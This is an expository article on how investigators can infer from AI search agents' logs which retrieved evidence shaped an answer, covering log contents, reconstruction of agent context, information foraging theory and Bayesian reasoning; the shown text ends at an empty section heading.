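# Inferring from an AI agent's search logs which evidence shaped its answer

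## What a search log records, and what it means for evidence to shape an answer

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by writing search queries, reading the results and deciding whether to search again or answer. The software that runs the model usually keeps a search log, which contains the queries in order, some or all of the results, the pages the agent opened, the reasoning text it wrote and its final answer. Someone who later wants to know why the agent answered as it did often has only this log, and must infer from it which evidence shaped the answer. That inference can be easy or nearly impossible, depending on what "shaped" means.

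### The agent loop

A run begins with a question. The model writes a few lines of reasoning about what information is still missing, then writes a query. A search tool returns a ranked list of documents, and the software copies some of their text into the model's context, which is the text available to the model for its next decision. The model reasons again, then opens one of the documents in full, writes another query (the change from one query to the next is a reformulation), or stops and answers.

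Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, studied a small agent of this kind that searches Wikipedia. Each of its queries brings back 50 paragraphs, of which the top ten can enter the context. It may search four times at most and has instructions never to repeat a query. Write $C_t$ for the reasoning and context accumulated by step $t$, and $D_t$ for the passages just shown. The next query then comes out of both together:

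$$(C_t, D_t) \rightarrow q_{t+1}$$

So a query at step four can draw on something the agent read at step one, and the query doesn't show where its words came from. Four searches is a short run by current standards. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents the runs of five agents as graphs with a node for each query. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-research questions, the median graph had 6 nodes for one agent and 103 for another.

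Besides its context, an agent can draw on prior knowledge, meaning what the model can state from training without retrieving anything. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues measure this by asking a model the question with no document attached. Sang and colleagues instead use the log, and count as prior knowledge anything in a query or answer that traces to neither the question nor an earlier result. Because this category is defined by exclusion, it may also include guesses and material whose source is missing from the log. Sang and colleagues treat unchecked recall in an answer as a risk, since knowledge from training goes out of date and models make things up.

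### What the log keeps

The fullest logs record every step an agent takes. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) reduce such logs to steps with four parts: what the agent observed (usually a representation of a web page), the reasoning it wrote, the action it took, and the web address where it acted. Two researchers went through 96 runs by hand and marked the steps a person would need to trace or verify the answer. The average run had 12.26 steps over 5.18 pages, but only a quarter of the steps and 42% of the pages were needed. The rest were mostly homepages loading, abandoned lines of search and failed interactions.

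Commercial services provide less information. OpenAI's documentation for its web search tool lists three kinds of logged action: searching, opening a page, and finding text within a page. A search entry usually includes the queries. The response also includes the URLs cited in the answer, and a developer can request a longer list of "sources". The documentation describes that list in one place as the URLs retrieved and in another as the URLs the model "consulted", which may not be the same.

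Anthropic's example of a logged search by its model Claude shows the query and each result's address, title and page age in plain text, but the text of the result is encrypted. Google Cloud's documentation for the same tool confirms that the results of intermediate searches are returned encrypted. A customer can see that Claude found the Wikipedia page on Claude Shannon, but not which sentences from the page reached the model.

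Search engines that serve other people's agents log even less. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analysed 14.44 million requests to DeepResearchGym, a search service for research use. Each log entry contains the query, the client's network address, the time, and a few settings such as the number of documents requested. It does not include the results, the answer, or any information about the model using the service or what that model has in memory.

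Even a complete log is a list in time order, and Sang and colleagues point out that this hides which results led to which queries. One result may feed several later queries, and several results may feed one. The model often writes down why it is searching, but *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, classifies any link taken from this reasoning text as the model's own declaration. The text can name a passage that had no influence or leave out one that did.

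### The sixth governor of Hawaii

In one example, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ask their agent for the political party of the 6th governor of Hawaii, who passed bills to help with global warming. The first search returns a passage stating that Linda Lingle served as 6th governor from 2002 to 2010, but it mentions no party or environmental law. The agent puts her name into its next query, which retrieves a passage identifying her as a Republican. The researchers argue that without the first passage, the agent would never learn whose party to look up. They call such a passage bridge evidence, meaning that it does not contain the answer but supplies what the agent needs for a later, successful query.

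This account comes from the paper's introduction. According to a later passage, the agent read at the first step that Lingle became the first Republican governor since 1962, which would put Lingle's party in the context before the second search began. The two accounts do not fit together well, and the second search is necessary only in the introduction's version.

### Five claims

Suppose someone looks at this run and says that a certain document shaped the answer. They could mean any of these:

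1. The search tool retrieved the document, that is, returned it for some query.
2. The software showed it to the model: its text entered the context.
3. It supplied words for a later query. Terms that stand in the document turn up, for the first time, in a query the agent wrote afterwards.
4. It supports the answer. Support is a relation of content: the document contains grounds for a claim in the answer.
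5. It influenced the answer. Influence is a causal relation: had the document been absent or different, the answer or the search would have differed.

Wang and colleagues distinguish support from influence by how one would check each. A person or a model can check support by comparing the document with the claim, without using the agent. To check influence, someone has to remove or change something and run the agent again.

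Here is the Hawaii run sorted by these claims, with two invented documents added to fill the gaps.

| Document | Retrieved | Shown | Words for a later query | Supports "Republican" | Influenced the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names Lingle as 6th governor | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Gives her party | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Gives her party again, a step later (invented) | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
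| Gives her party, but ranks 30th (invented) | yes | no | no | yes | no |

The document at rank 30 doesn't enter the context because only the top ten can. This agent's software also leaves out any paragraph that is already in the context when a later query returns it. With Claude, the difference between what the search retrieves and what the model sees can be larger. Anthropic describes a setup where a program processes the search results and Claude reads the program's output instead of the results. A page could then influence the answer through that output even if none of its text reaches the model.

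A passage in the context may also contribute nothing to the next query. The agent receives up to ten passages at each step, and a query has room for the wording of only one or two. Passages the agent reads just before answering can't contribute to a later query because none follows.

The Lingle passage supplies words without supporting the answer, though how clearly this holds depends on the answer's phrasing. The agent has instructions to reply with a name, date, place or short phrase, and the passage offers no support for the single word "Republican". Had the agent replied that Linda Lingle, the 6th governor, was a Republican, the passage would have supported the part about her being the 6th governor but not the part about her party.

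When a passage supports an answer without influencing it, the usual reason is that the agent had already read the fact elsewhere or the model had learned it in training. The "yes" entries in the last column are therefore open to doubt, because they depend on the assumption that the model had not already learned who Lingle was or what party she belonged to. If it had, it might have included her name in the second query anyway, and the match between passage and query would be a coincidence. Ning and colleagues, who measure such word matches across their logs, express the same reservation.

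The five claims also do not form a sequence in which each requires the one before it. The Lingle passage has influence but provides no support, and the same would be true of a false document that misled the agent. A passage that rules out a candidate can redirect the search even if none of its words appear in the next query.

A citation is a sixth thing, the agent's own statement that a source supports its answer. Its connection to the other five can be weak. In *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the same model two versions of a search tool's relevance scores, one sound and one corrupted by a faulty graphics processor. They recorded separately which documents the tool returned, which the agent read and which sentences it cited. One task was to judge a claim that reactive oxygen molecules switch on the protein FoxO3a when neurons die. The agent cited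 a sentence about oxygen molecules and autophagy when it had the sound scores, and one about how oxygen molecules sense the size of microbes when it had the corrupted scores. Neither sentence supports the claim, but both runs returned the verdict that the benchmark counts as correct.

The corrupted scores thus influenced what the agent read and cited but not its verdict, so anyone who says that evidence influenced an agent needs to specify what it influenced. The finding is narrow. Of 27 combinations of corrupted scores and scientific claim, four produced the same change in reading and citation in all eight repeats with this agent's model, and three produced a repeatable change in citation with a second model. All seven results came from just two scientific claims.

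### Clicks and reading time

Researchers who study how people search can use clicks and reading time. A click means someone judged a title and snippet promising enough to open the page, and a long stay suggests they found something there. An agent that receives ten passages in one block doesn't choose which to open, so there are no clicks to record. Ning and colleagues note that agents process results programmatically and leave no direct trace of what they found useful.

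When OpenAI's log for a browsing agent shows that the model opened a page, it records a choice, much as a click does, but it is weak evidence of anything more. In the HANSEL sample, more than half of the page visits were to pages with nothing a person would need to verify the answer.

The time between requests is a worse guide to which evidence shaped the answer. In the DeepResearchGym logs, 56% of the intervals between one request and the next are ten seconds or less, and 89% are under a minute, whereas studies of people trying to learn about a subject report median reading times of several minutes. But the intervals also include the model's computation, network delay, and any batching or scheduling by the client, so they don't measure reading time. Even an exact measurement of reading time would cover the whole context and couldn't be divided among the passages.

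### Who needs which claim

A person checking an agent's answer mostly needs to know whether the evidence supports it. If a page gives Lingle's party, it matters little to that person whether the agent relied on the page or on memory. The check is hard because a page may support an answer only in a certain state. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent asked to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. It correctly set the student filter and sorted by price, but it searched Highland Park instead of Detroit. An ordinary source link may open the page without any of these settings, which hides the mistake. In their study, 14 participants checked answers both with source links and with a tool that restored the relevant pages to the state the agent had seen. On the tasks they got right, they took an average of 168 seconds with source links and 130 seconds with the tool.

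Developers are usually looking for the cause of a failure, and the weaker claims are often enough to find it. If the tool never returned the passage with Lingle's party, the fault lies in the query or the index. If the tool returned it at rank 30, the fault lies in the ranking, and a better model would not have helped. Building a search engine for agents requires a measure of influence, because a ranking tuned to passages that contain answers would not specifically favour the one that only names Lingle. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues measure influence by deleting one document at a time and letting the agent continue from there. The operator of a service like DeepResearchGym never sees an answer and can only check which words the results share with later queries.

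What an auditor must establish depends on the charge. A log that stores what entered the context is enough to settle whether a retracted study or a confidential file was shown to the model. To hold a source or a component responsible for the outcome, the auditor must show that it influenced the outcome. Wang and colleagues insist that no log can record influence, because a log can record that one agent sent another a message but not that the outcome would have been different without it. They want claims of influence reported as inferred and then validated, for instance by replay, which means restarting a logged run from a chosen step, usually after changing one thing. Auditors also have to trust the log, which often belongs to somebody else. None of the logging systems that the survey compares is reported to sign its logs or otherwise protect them against later edits.

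## Rebuilding what the agent saw

To tell which evidence shaped an answer, an investigator needs to know what text the agent had in its context at each step. Most logs don't contain that text, so the investigator has to reconstruct it by grouping the requests into runs, recovering the results of each query, working out which text reached the model, and marking whatever is still missing. The steps go in this order because mistakes carry forward. For example, assigning a query to the wrong run makes it look as though the agent read results it never saw.

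The DeepResearchGym logs make a good main case because analysts have to rebuild almost everything. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) describes a service that searches fixed copies of the web and records queries only from users who opt in, so the logs may not represent even its own users. Ning and colleagues later analysed 14.44 million requests, sent from 558 network addresses between June and December 2025. Each query is logged with its settings, including how thoroughly to search and which corpus, or document collection, to use, but no field identifies the run.

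### Grouping requests into runs

Researchers who study people's search logs usually start a new session after a 30-minute gap. This rule fails for agents for two reasons. First, an agent can send several queries at once. The search tool in *DeepResearcher* (2025), for instance, accepts a list of queries in a single call. Second, many agents can share one address. The DeepResearchGym logs average about 7,100 sessions per address over six months, so unrelated runs probably overlap, with no pause to separate them.

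Ning and colleagues therefore group queries mainly by meaning. They sampled about 200,000 queries, paired each with the query nearest in time from the same address, and used a language model, GPT-5 nano, to label whether the two belonged to the same research task. They then trained a small neural network to predict these labels from embeddings of the two queries (lists of numbers that represent their meaning). The network outputs a continuity score between 0 and 1, and it matched the labels on 94% of pairs held back from training.

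The software uses this score to group each address's queries into sessions, taking the queries in order. It compares each new query with the latest query of every active session and adds it to the session with the highest score. It starts a new session instead if that score is below 0.5 or if more than ten minutes have passed since that session's last query. The ten-minute cutoff has little effect, because under 1% of the query pairs that the network classified as continuous were more than ten minutes apart. This produced 3.97 million sessions.

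The 94% figure measures only agreement with another language model, since nobody knows the true runs. The researchers also read 100 random sessions, set aside four unusually long ones, and found that each of the other 96 had a single objective. Reading sessions this way can reveal one that mixes two tasks, but not a run that the software has split, because each half looks coherent by itself.

Splitting a run by mistake is a particular worry for bridge documents. An agent that has just learned the name Linda Lingle may write a query with no words in common with its query about the 6th governor of Hawaii, and the network is given only the two queries, not the passage that connects them. About 48% of the sessions consist of a single query, and there is no way to tell from the logs how many of those are fragments of longer runs. The opposite error, merging several runs into one, is likely when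 a developer runs the same question several times at once, because the queries then look continuous.

Even a correctly grouped session can mislead, because the agent may have sent two neighbouring queries at the same time. The log records only the time of each request, but that allows a partial test. Ning, Coelho and colleagues report that the service answers in under half a second. If the second request arrived before the service could have answered the first, the first query's results can't have shaped the second query.

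Other researchers mostly have to accept this grouping. The public logs contain anonymous session numbers instead of the addresses, so nobody outside can repeat the procedure from the beginning.

### Recovering the results

To find out what each query had returned, Ning and colleagues resent the logged queries to the service with their original settings. This is possible because the service searches frozen collections, ClueWeb22 from 2022 and a FineWeb snapshot from the end of 2024, whereas a live search engine's results would have changed in the meantime.

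Rebuilding what the agent saw requires the search settings as well as the query. The service compares a query only with a list of promising candidates, so it misses some of the closest matches. In a test by Ning, Coelho and colleagues, the search found 90% of the true top ten with a list of 100 candidates and 95% with a list of 500. Resending the query with a different setting could therefore return documents that the agent never received.

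The 2025 paper describes the service's index as the English part of ClueWeb22-B, about 87 million pages from the most visited part of the web, but the log study names a different subset, ClueWeb22-A-EN. If the operators changed subsets during logging, some of the rebuilt results would be wrong, and the change would not appear in the log because its corpus field distinguishes only ClueWeb22 from FineWeb. The change may instead have come before logging began, or one of the papers may have the name wrong.

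Ning and colleagues used the rebuilt results to measure how often new query words had already appeared in earlier results. They describe the rebuilt results as evidence the service could return, not as an observation of what the agent attended to or kept. In terms of the five claims, the procedure gives good grounds for "retrieved" but none for "shown".

### Repeating a search on the live web

Many agents search the live web, where this method works much less well. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) ran the same queries twice, about two months apart, and compared the links by Jaccard similarity, the number of links in both sets divided by the number in either. Google's ordinary results scored 45%, which for two lists of ten means about six links in common. AI Overviews, the generated summaries Google shows with its results, scored 18%.

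Changed and deleted pages only partly explain why a repeated search returns different results. *On YouTube Search API Use in Research* (2025) repeated searches limited to a past period, so that newly posted videos could not affect the results. After three months, similarity to the first set had still fallen to about 0.3. Deletions can't account for this, because later searches also returned videos that earlier ones had left out. Requests for a video by its identifier did not drift this way. A log that records result identifiers is therefore a much better basis for rebuilding what the agent saw than one that records only queries, although a web address is a weaker identifier than a video ID because its page may change.

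Rerunning the whole agent is an even less reliable way to recover what it saw. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) gave one commercial agent the same prompt ten times and compared its reports. The median similarity between the sources cited in two runs was just over 0.01, which would be about one shared source if each report cited fifty. The organisations, people and AI models mentioned in the reports overlapped more, at about 0.12, so even a similar-looking report is poor evidence that the agent read the same pages.

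The remedy is to save the search results when the agent receives them. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), which presents a benchmark that uses the commercial search service Tavily, recommends releasing the raw search responses along with the models' outputs. Others can then replay the saved snippets instead of recovering an earlier state of the web. *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026) discusses the same need in systematic reviewing, where a published search strategy should produce a fixed set of results. It mentions time-stamps that let a searcher rerun an old query and get the same ranked list. This presumably requires an index that keeps its earlier states.

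### Intercepting the search as it happens

Whoever runs the agent can avoid most of this reconstruction by recording each run as it happens. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this for two open agents, Search-R1 and AutoRefine, which write special markers around each query. The recording software processes the text as the model generates it and saves each query once it is complete. When the search tool responds, the software copies the identifiers of the returned documents before their text enters the context. It also saves the reasoning between searches and the final answer. If a run breaks off halfway, there is still a log up to that point.

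The resulting dataset, the Agentic Search Queryset (ASQ), draws on about 205,000 questions from three public collections. It has separate files for queries, ranked document identifiers, reasoning text and answers. Every row has the original question's identifier, and every row outside the answers file also has a step number, so the grouping problem doesn't arise.

ASQ also includes runs in which the agent never searched, which a search service could not log. In one setup, the smaller version of Search-R1 answered nearly all of 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. It made only 296 searches, so it must have answered most of the questions without searching. If it had been a client of DeepResearchGym, those runs would have left no rows in the service's log, and anyone using that log to estimate how much agents depend on retrieval would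 have missed them.

ASQ does not capture ordinary use. Its agents are small models answering benchmark questions, whereas the DeepResearchGym requests come from whatever outside clients were doing. Pezzuti and colleagues left out commercial agents because these do not expose the intermediate data. *PatchScout* (2026), a study of methods for collecting web data, met the same limit. Claude Deep Research gave no statistics on tool calls or tokens (the word fragments that models process), and Gemini Deep Research gave only a total token count.

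### From retrieved to shown

ASQ stores document identifiers without the text, to save space. Anyone with the same document collections can still recover the text the agent saw by looking up the identifiers and applying the settings that Pezzuti and colleagues report. The agent received the top three documents, cut off after 512 tokens, with titles for two of the three collections.

The DeepResearchGym log doesn't record how much of the search results reached the agent's model. It gives the number of documents a client requested, usually one, five or ten, but the client might have passed the model only some of them, or only the opening of each. DeepResearchGym's search model processes up to 8,192 tokens of a document, so a page can match a query because of a passage far down the text. If the client cut pages at 512 tokens, that passage would never reach the agent's model. The rebuilt results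 would still contain it, and a word in the next query might seem to come from it.

Some software also holds back documents that the model has already seen. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added such a filter to Search-R1 in *Test-Time Strategies for More Efficient and Accurate Agentic RAG*. It keeps a list of every document shown during the run and replaces any repeat with the next unseen document in the ranking. Suppose the agent saw documents A and B after its first query, and its second query returns A, B, C, D and E. The model then receives C, D and E, but someone who repeats the second query and takes the top three results gets A, B and C. To reconstruct what the model received, they would need to know about the filter and work through the run from its first query, so an error in grouping queries into runs could make the reconstruction wrong.

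Another model may also rewrite the search results before the agent reads them. In a second variant by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini extracts what seems useful from each set of documents and adds it to running notes. Their paper is not quite clear about what the agent then reads. According to the detailed description, it reads the notes and the latest documents together, but according to the overview, it receives a reformulated version of the documents. If the overview is right, the agent never saw the original wording.

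Opened pages have the same problem. When *PatchScout* ran the DeepResearcher agent, a separate model summarised each page before the agent read it. This was not the model the original agent used for summaries, so the agent could read different text after opening the same page. A logged page visit shows only that the summariser received the page, so one needs the summary to know what the agent read.

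A customer who wants to read the text behind Claude's encrypted results has to fetch the page again. The customer can at least use the logged page age, April 30, 2025 in Anthropic's example, to check whether the page has changed since.

### Marking what is missing

The last step is to label every item in the rebuilt run as logged, rebuilt or missing. Without the labels, a reader will easily mistake a rebuilt result for a logged one. The table compares the two datasets and shows what can't be inferred when each field is missing.

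| Field | DeepResearchGym logs | ASQ | What one cannot infer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | no, but can be rebuilt | identifiers and ranks | Whether the search tool ever returned a given source |
| Shown text | no | no, but can be rebuilt | Whether the model had a passage before it when it wrote the next query |
| Page visits | no | these agents don't open pages | Whether a detail absent from the snippets came from a full page or from prior knowledge |
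| Reasoning text | no | yes | What reason the agent gave for a query, or whether it said it had ruled out a candidate |
| Context edits | no | none reported | Whether a passage shown early in the run was still in the context later |
| Model version | no | yes | Whether a replay uses the same agent, and what that agent could have known from training |

Page visits in DeepResearchGym use a separate function that returns a page's archived text when a client supplies the address. The table of search requests has no field for these calls, so an agent may have read a full page without the table recording it. The field for context edits applies to agents that summarise or delete parts of their own context during a run. For these agents, even a perfect record of what the software showed at each step is not enough to reconstruct the context at the end.

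If a developer can save only one of these, the text shown to the agent is the best choice because it already reflects every cutoff, substitution and rewrite. A search service can't save this text because it has no access to what its clients do with the results. The model version takes almost no effort to record but is easy to forget. Pezzuti and colleagues chose open agents partly because companies change or withdraw commercial ones without documenting it. After such a change, replaying the old log tests a different agent from the one that produced it.

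## Reading the choice of the next search

Once an investigator has rebuilt the run, each query the agent wrote may reveal which documents it was acting on, because it could have written many others. To make this inference, the investigator needs a model of how searchers choose. The best-developed models describe people and come from a theory that treats looking for information as a kind of foraging for food.

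### Patches, scent and diet

Biologists have long used mathematical models to work out how an animal should divide its time between places to feed. In *Information foraging*, Pirolli and Card (1999) applied these models to people using information systems. They assumed that searchers tend to adopt the habits that bring them the most valuable information for the resources they use, mainly time and effort.

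In this theory, a patch is a place where information is clustered, such as a website or a list of search results, and the patch model covers how long to stay there. Information scent refers to the cues, such as titles and snippets, that a searcher uses to estimate how useful a source will be before opening it. The diet model covers which kinds of item are worth pursuing.

The earlier paper *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments* (Pirolli and Card, 1995) explains the diet model. The searcher ranks kinds of item by expected gain divided by handling time, and accepts a lower-ranked kind only if its rate of gain is at least the average for everything ranked above it, because handling a poor item takes time away from better ones. The supply of poor items doesn't affect this choice, so junk mail that isn't worth reading is still not worth reading when more of it arrives. A document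 the searcher skipped may therefore have been relevant, but less worthwhile than something else available at the time.

Pirolli and Card use the optimum to describe an adaptation that would be advantageous, though other pressures may prevent it. They don't claim that people are perfectly rational.

### When to leave a patch

Suppose that reaching a new patch takes time $s$, that staying there for time $t$ yields a total gain $g(t)$, and that all patches are alike. The searcher's average rate of gain is then

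$$R(t) = \frac{g(t)}{s+t}$$

To find the best stay $t^*$, set the derivative of $R$ to zero. This gives $g'(t^*)(s+t^*) = g(t^*)$, or

$$g'(t^*) = \frac{g(t^*)}{s+t^*} = R(t^*)$$

The left side is the rate of gain from the patch at the moment of leaving. The right side is the average rate of gain, including travel time. So the searcher should leave when the current rate has fallen to the average. In 1976 the biologist Eric Charnov proved a general version of this rule, the marginal value theorem, which also covers patches of different kinds.

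In this example, someone reads whole pages of results on one topic. Reading $n$ pages yields a gain of $1 - 0.5^n$, so each page adds half as much as the one before. Each page takes 1 unit of time to read. The table shows the average gain per unit of time for two different times needed to switch to a new topic.

| Pages read | Total gain | Rate if switching costs 2 | Rate if switching costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
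| 1 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.75 | **0.188** | 0.107 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.175 | **0.109** |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.156 | 0.104 |

The best stay is two pages when switching takes 2 units of effort and three pages when it takes 5, even though the results are identical. A longer stay therefore does not necessarily mean that the results were richer.

Better results can even reduce the time a searcher should spend on them. If $n$ pages yield $1 - 0.25^n$, the first page yields 0.75, and with a switching time of 2 the searcher does best to leave after that page. Pirolli and Card made this argument about Scatter/Gather, an interface that sorted a large document collection into clusters. It listed the titles in each cluster in no particular order, so the gain rose linearly and searchers had no reason to leave a worthwhile cluster before the end. They argued that ordering the titles by relevance would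 increase the rate of gain and reduce the time people should spend in each cluster.

Comparing stays within a single run works somewhat better. When patches differ, the rule is to leave each one once its next page would yield less than the overall average. If that average is 0.188, the rule gives two pages to an ordinary topic from the table and three to a rare topic whose pages each yield twice as much. So a stay longer than the same searcher's other stays is some evidence of richer results, provided that switching takes about the same effort each time.

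### Following a scent

Scent matters more for the choice of where to go next. Fu and Pirolli (2007), in *SNIF-ACT*, built a computer model of people browsing the web that calculates the scent of a link from its words. Someone looking for medical treatments for cancer might see a link containing the words "cell", "patient", "dose" and "beam". None of these is in the goal, but all of them tend to appear near words that are. For a goal $G$ and a link $L$, the scent is

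$$IS(G,L) = \sum_{i \in G}\sum_{j \in L} W_j S_{ji}$$

$S_{ji}$ measures how strongly word $j$ in the link is associated with word $i$ in the goal. Fu and Pirolli estimated it by comparing how often the two words occur near each other in large collections of text with how often they would by chance. $W_j$ is the attention given to word $j$, which shrinks as the link gets longer.

The chance that a person clicks a given link depends on the scent of every link in the set $C$ on the page:

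$$P(L \mid C) = \frac{e^{IS(G,L)/\tau}}{\sum_{K \in C} e^{IS(G,K)/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how random the choice is, and Fu and Pirolli set it to 1. If a page has three links with scents of 2, 1 and 0, the chance of a click on the first is 67%. Adding a fourth link with a scent of 2 lowers that chance to 40%, although the first link has not changed. An investigator trying to explain a click therefore needs the whole list the searcher saw.

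Fu and Pirolli tested the first version of the model on four people doing two tasks, one of which was to find a set of posters for the film *Antz*. Of the 91 links they clicked, 19 were the model's top-ranked link on the page and 15 were its second-ranked. Only two were the link at the top of the page. Scent predicted the choices better than position did, but about four times in five people clicked a link other than the one the model ranked highest.

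The results on leaving a website were weaker. Average scent fell just before people left, as the theory predicts, but the drop was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.56).

In a second version of the model, the user reads links one at a time and may click as soon as one seems good enough. This version fitted data from 74 people better than the first. If people do read this way, they may never have looked at a link they didn't click.

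Fu and Pirolli left out 28% of the logged actions in the first study, such as typing a web address or using a bookmark, because these depended more on what the person already knew than on what was on the screen. Writing a query is arguably closer to typing an address than to clicking a link, because the searcher has to supply the words. The evidence for scent is therefore strongest for clicking links, which many search agents never do.

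### When the need itself changes

SNIF-ACT also assumes that the goal stays the same throughout the task. Bates (1989) had already argued, in *The design of browsing and berrypicking techniques for the online search interface*, that the goal often changes in real searches. The standard model of the time matched a single query against a database to produce a single set of results. Some systems revised the query after the user had marked the good documents, but only to describe the same need better. Experiments with these systems would have been invalid if users had read those documents and decided to look for something else.

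In what Bates calls an evolving search, each new piece of information can give the searcher new ideas and change how they conceive of the query. The searcher also collects useful material bit by bit instead of in one final set, which Bates calls berrypicking. Her evidence came largely from studies of academics, particularly in the social sciences and humanities, many of whom preferred following footnotes to searching an index by subject. A searcher who follows a footnote doesn't have to describe the subject, so the next search may consist of an author's name and share no words with the original question.

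This makes scent hard to calculate from a log, because the formula requires a goal. The Hawaii agent's goal is at first to find the 6th governor's party and, after it reads the first passage, to find Linda Lingle's party. A page about Lingle's early career could look like a digression under the first goal but an obvious choice under the second. The investigator has to infer the current goal from the log, and the best evidence is often the query that the goal is supposed to explain.

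### From a query back to a document

All these models run forwards, from what the searcher has seen to what the searcher does next. The investigator knows what the agent did next and wants to work back to what it was acting on, which calls for Bayes' rule. Let $U$ mean that the agent used a certain document in writing its next query $q$, and $\bar{U}$ that it didn't. Then

$$\frac{P(U \mid q)}{P(\bar{U} \mid q)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(\bar{U})} \times \frac{P(q \mid U)}{P(q \mid \bar{U})}$$

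Seeing the agent's next query multiplies the odds that the agent used a document by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the query if the agent used the document divided by its probability if the agent didn't. If the two probabilities are equal, the odds don't change, even if the query closely matches the document.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that before seeing the query containing Lingle's name we assign a 50% probability that the agent used the passage. An agent that uses the passage puts her name in its next query 90% of the time. If the model did not learn in training who the 6th governor was, it might produce the name without using the passage 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 90, and the probability that the agent used the passage rises to about 99%. If the model did learn the name in training, it might produce it without using the passage 60% of the time.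 The ratio is then 1.5, and the probability rises only to 60%.

An investigator usually doesn't know whether the model already knew the name. If there is a 20% chance that it did, the probability of writing the name without the passage is $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.01 = 0.128$. The ratio is then about 7, and the probability that the model used the passage is 88%. Even a modest chance of prior knowledge makes the match much weaker evidence.

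The word "Hawaii" in the same query tells us almost nothing about which evidence the agent used, because it was in the question and the agent would probably have written it anyway. Lingle's name also can't show which passage the agent used if two passages in its context mention her. The query would be about equally likely whichever of the two it used, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1.

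An agent can also use a passage in this sense without the passage influencing its query. It might take the name from the passage when it would otherwise have recalled it from training and written the same query.

$P(q \mid \bar{U})$ is the hard number to estimate. Asking the model who the 6th governor was, with no documents attached, gives a rough estimate. Replaying the step many times with the passage removed, and counting how often her name still appears, gives a better one.

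### Looking and using

Psychologists who study decisions have a similar problem with people, and one response has been process tracing, which means recording more of how a person reaches a decision. Mouselab, a computer program for this, might show a table of cars with each price and mileage hidden in its own box, which opens only while the mouse pointer is over it. The program records which boxes a person opens, in what order and for how long. Eye tracking gives a similar record from where the eyes rest, without hiding anything.

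Both methods record what information a person acquired, but researchers disagree about whether that shows what the person used. The argument in favour is that looking takes effort, so people should mostly look at what they need. The order in which they look can also suggest a strategy, since someone who opens all the prices in turn is probably comparing prices. But a person may open a box out of curiosity, read the mileage and give it no weight. Two different strategies may also involve opening the same boxes. Mouselab also hides the information, so each look takes more effort, which could change how people search.

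Fu and Pirolli had unusually full records for their four participants. Their software logged keystrokes and mouse movements, saved each page and matched eye movements to particular links. They also filmed the participants thinking aloud. The logger and eye tracker did not show how participants had read and judged the links, so Fu and Pirolli worked this out by analysing the whole record, including speech. Just before switching sites, participants often made remarks such as "maybe I should try another search engine", which gave a reason for leaving that eye movements do not show.

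We mostly can't infer which passages mattered to an agent from the effort it spent looking at them, because the passages arrive in one block and the model doesn't choose which to look at. Opening a full page is a choice, so it is closer to opening a box in Mouselab, where participants open boxes to see the information inside. The agent's reasoning text is the closest equivalent to a person thinking aloud, but it may misreport what influenced the agent.

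### Whether agents forage

Foraging theory bases its predictions on the effort of searching, which is different when a language model does the searching. *Information Farming* (Azzopardi and Roegiest, 2026) argues that people using generative AI now spend less effort going from source to source and more on shaping what the system writes. For the agent, a query on a new topic may take no more effort than another query on the old one. If switching takes no effort in the page example, it is always best to leave after one page.

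An agent often can't choose how many results to go through for each query. The agents that Pezzuti and colleagues recorded received three documents per query and couldn't ask for the next three, and clients of DeepResearchGym mostly request a fixed number of results. The agent can still choose how to word the next query and whether to write one at all, which is a matter of stopping rules.

Pezzuti and colleagues analysed this wording as a Markov process, in which the chance of each step depends only on the one before it. They labelled each query by how it related to earlier ones. A query could expand the previous one, cut words from it, repeat it exactly, or return to an older query from the same run. Everything else counted as a substantial change. They then calculated how often each label followed another and compared the results with figures for human searchers in a 2006 study of web search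 logs.

Agents returned to older queries more than people did, but they were less likely to repeat the query they had just sent. On a set of open-ended research questions, the overall rate of exact repetition within a session was 5% for agents and 12% for people. Part of the difference arises because a click for more results counts as a repeated query in the human logs.

Agents expanded or trimmed their queries only early in a run. Later they tended to alternate between changing a query substantially and returning to an old one, which Pezzuti and colleagues interpret as trial and error by an agent that may be stuck. One run lasted 186 steps, and because the analysis pools transitions from all runs, a loop that long counts far more than an ordinary two-query run.

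The most relevant result on scent comes from comparing two search tools. One ranked documents by matching keywords, and the other used a neural network to reorder the top thousand of those documents before the agent received any. The transitions were nearly identical with both tools, and Pezzuti and colleagues conclude that the way agents reformulate queries doesn't depend on how well retrieval works. This is evidence against a scent-driven reading, because agents that followed scent would probably behave differently when given different documents.

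It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the labels don't record what the queries are about. If an agent asks about Lingle after reading one passage and about another governor after reading a different one, both queries count as a substantial change. The transitions get the same label even though the passage determined the query.

The same paper's search counts also suggest that retrieval makes a difference, since at least one agent searched more or less often depending on what it retrieved. On about 101,000 questions from MS MARCO, a collection of real web queries, the larger version of Search-R1 made about 245,000 searches with keyword ranking alone and 192,000 with the neural reordering. On HotpotQA, it made 18% more searches with keyword ranking alone. The other agents searched about as often per question in both setups.

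The labels are close to useless to an investigator using Bayes' rule. If an agent is about as likely to make a substantial change whatever it has read, seeing one is almost no evidence of which document it used. The investigator has to rely on the content of the query, and much of that carries over from one query to the next. Queries written for the same original question had an average Jaccard similarity of 35% on HotpotQA and 83% on the open-ended questions.

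### Training an agent to forage

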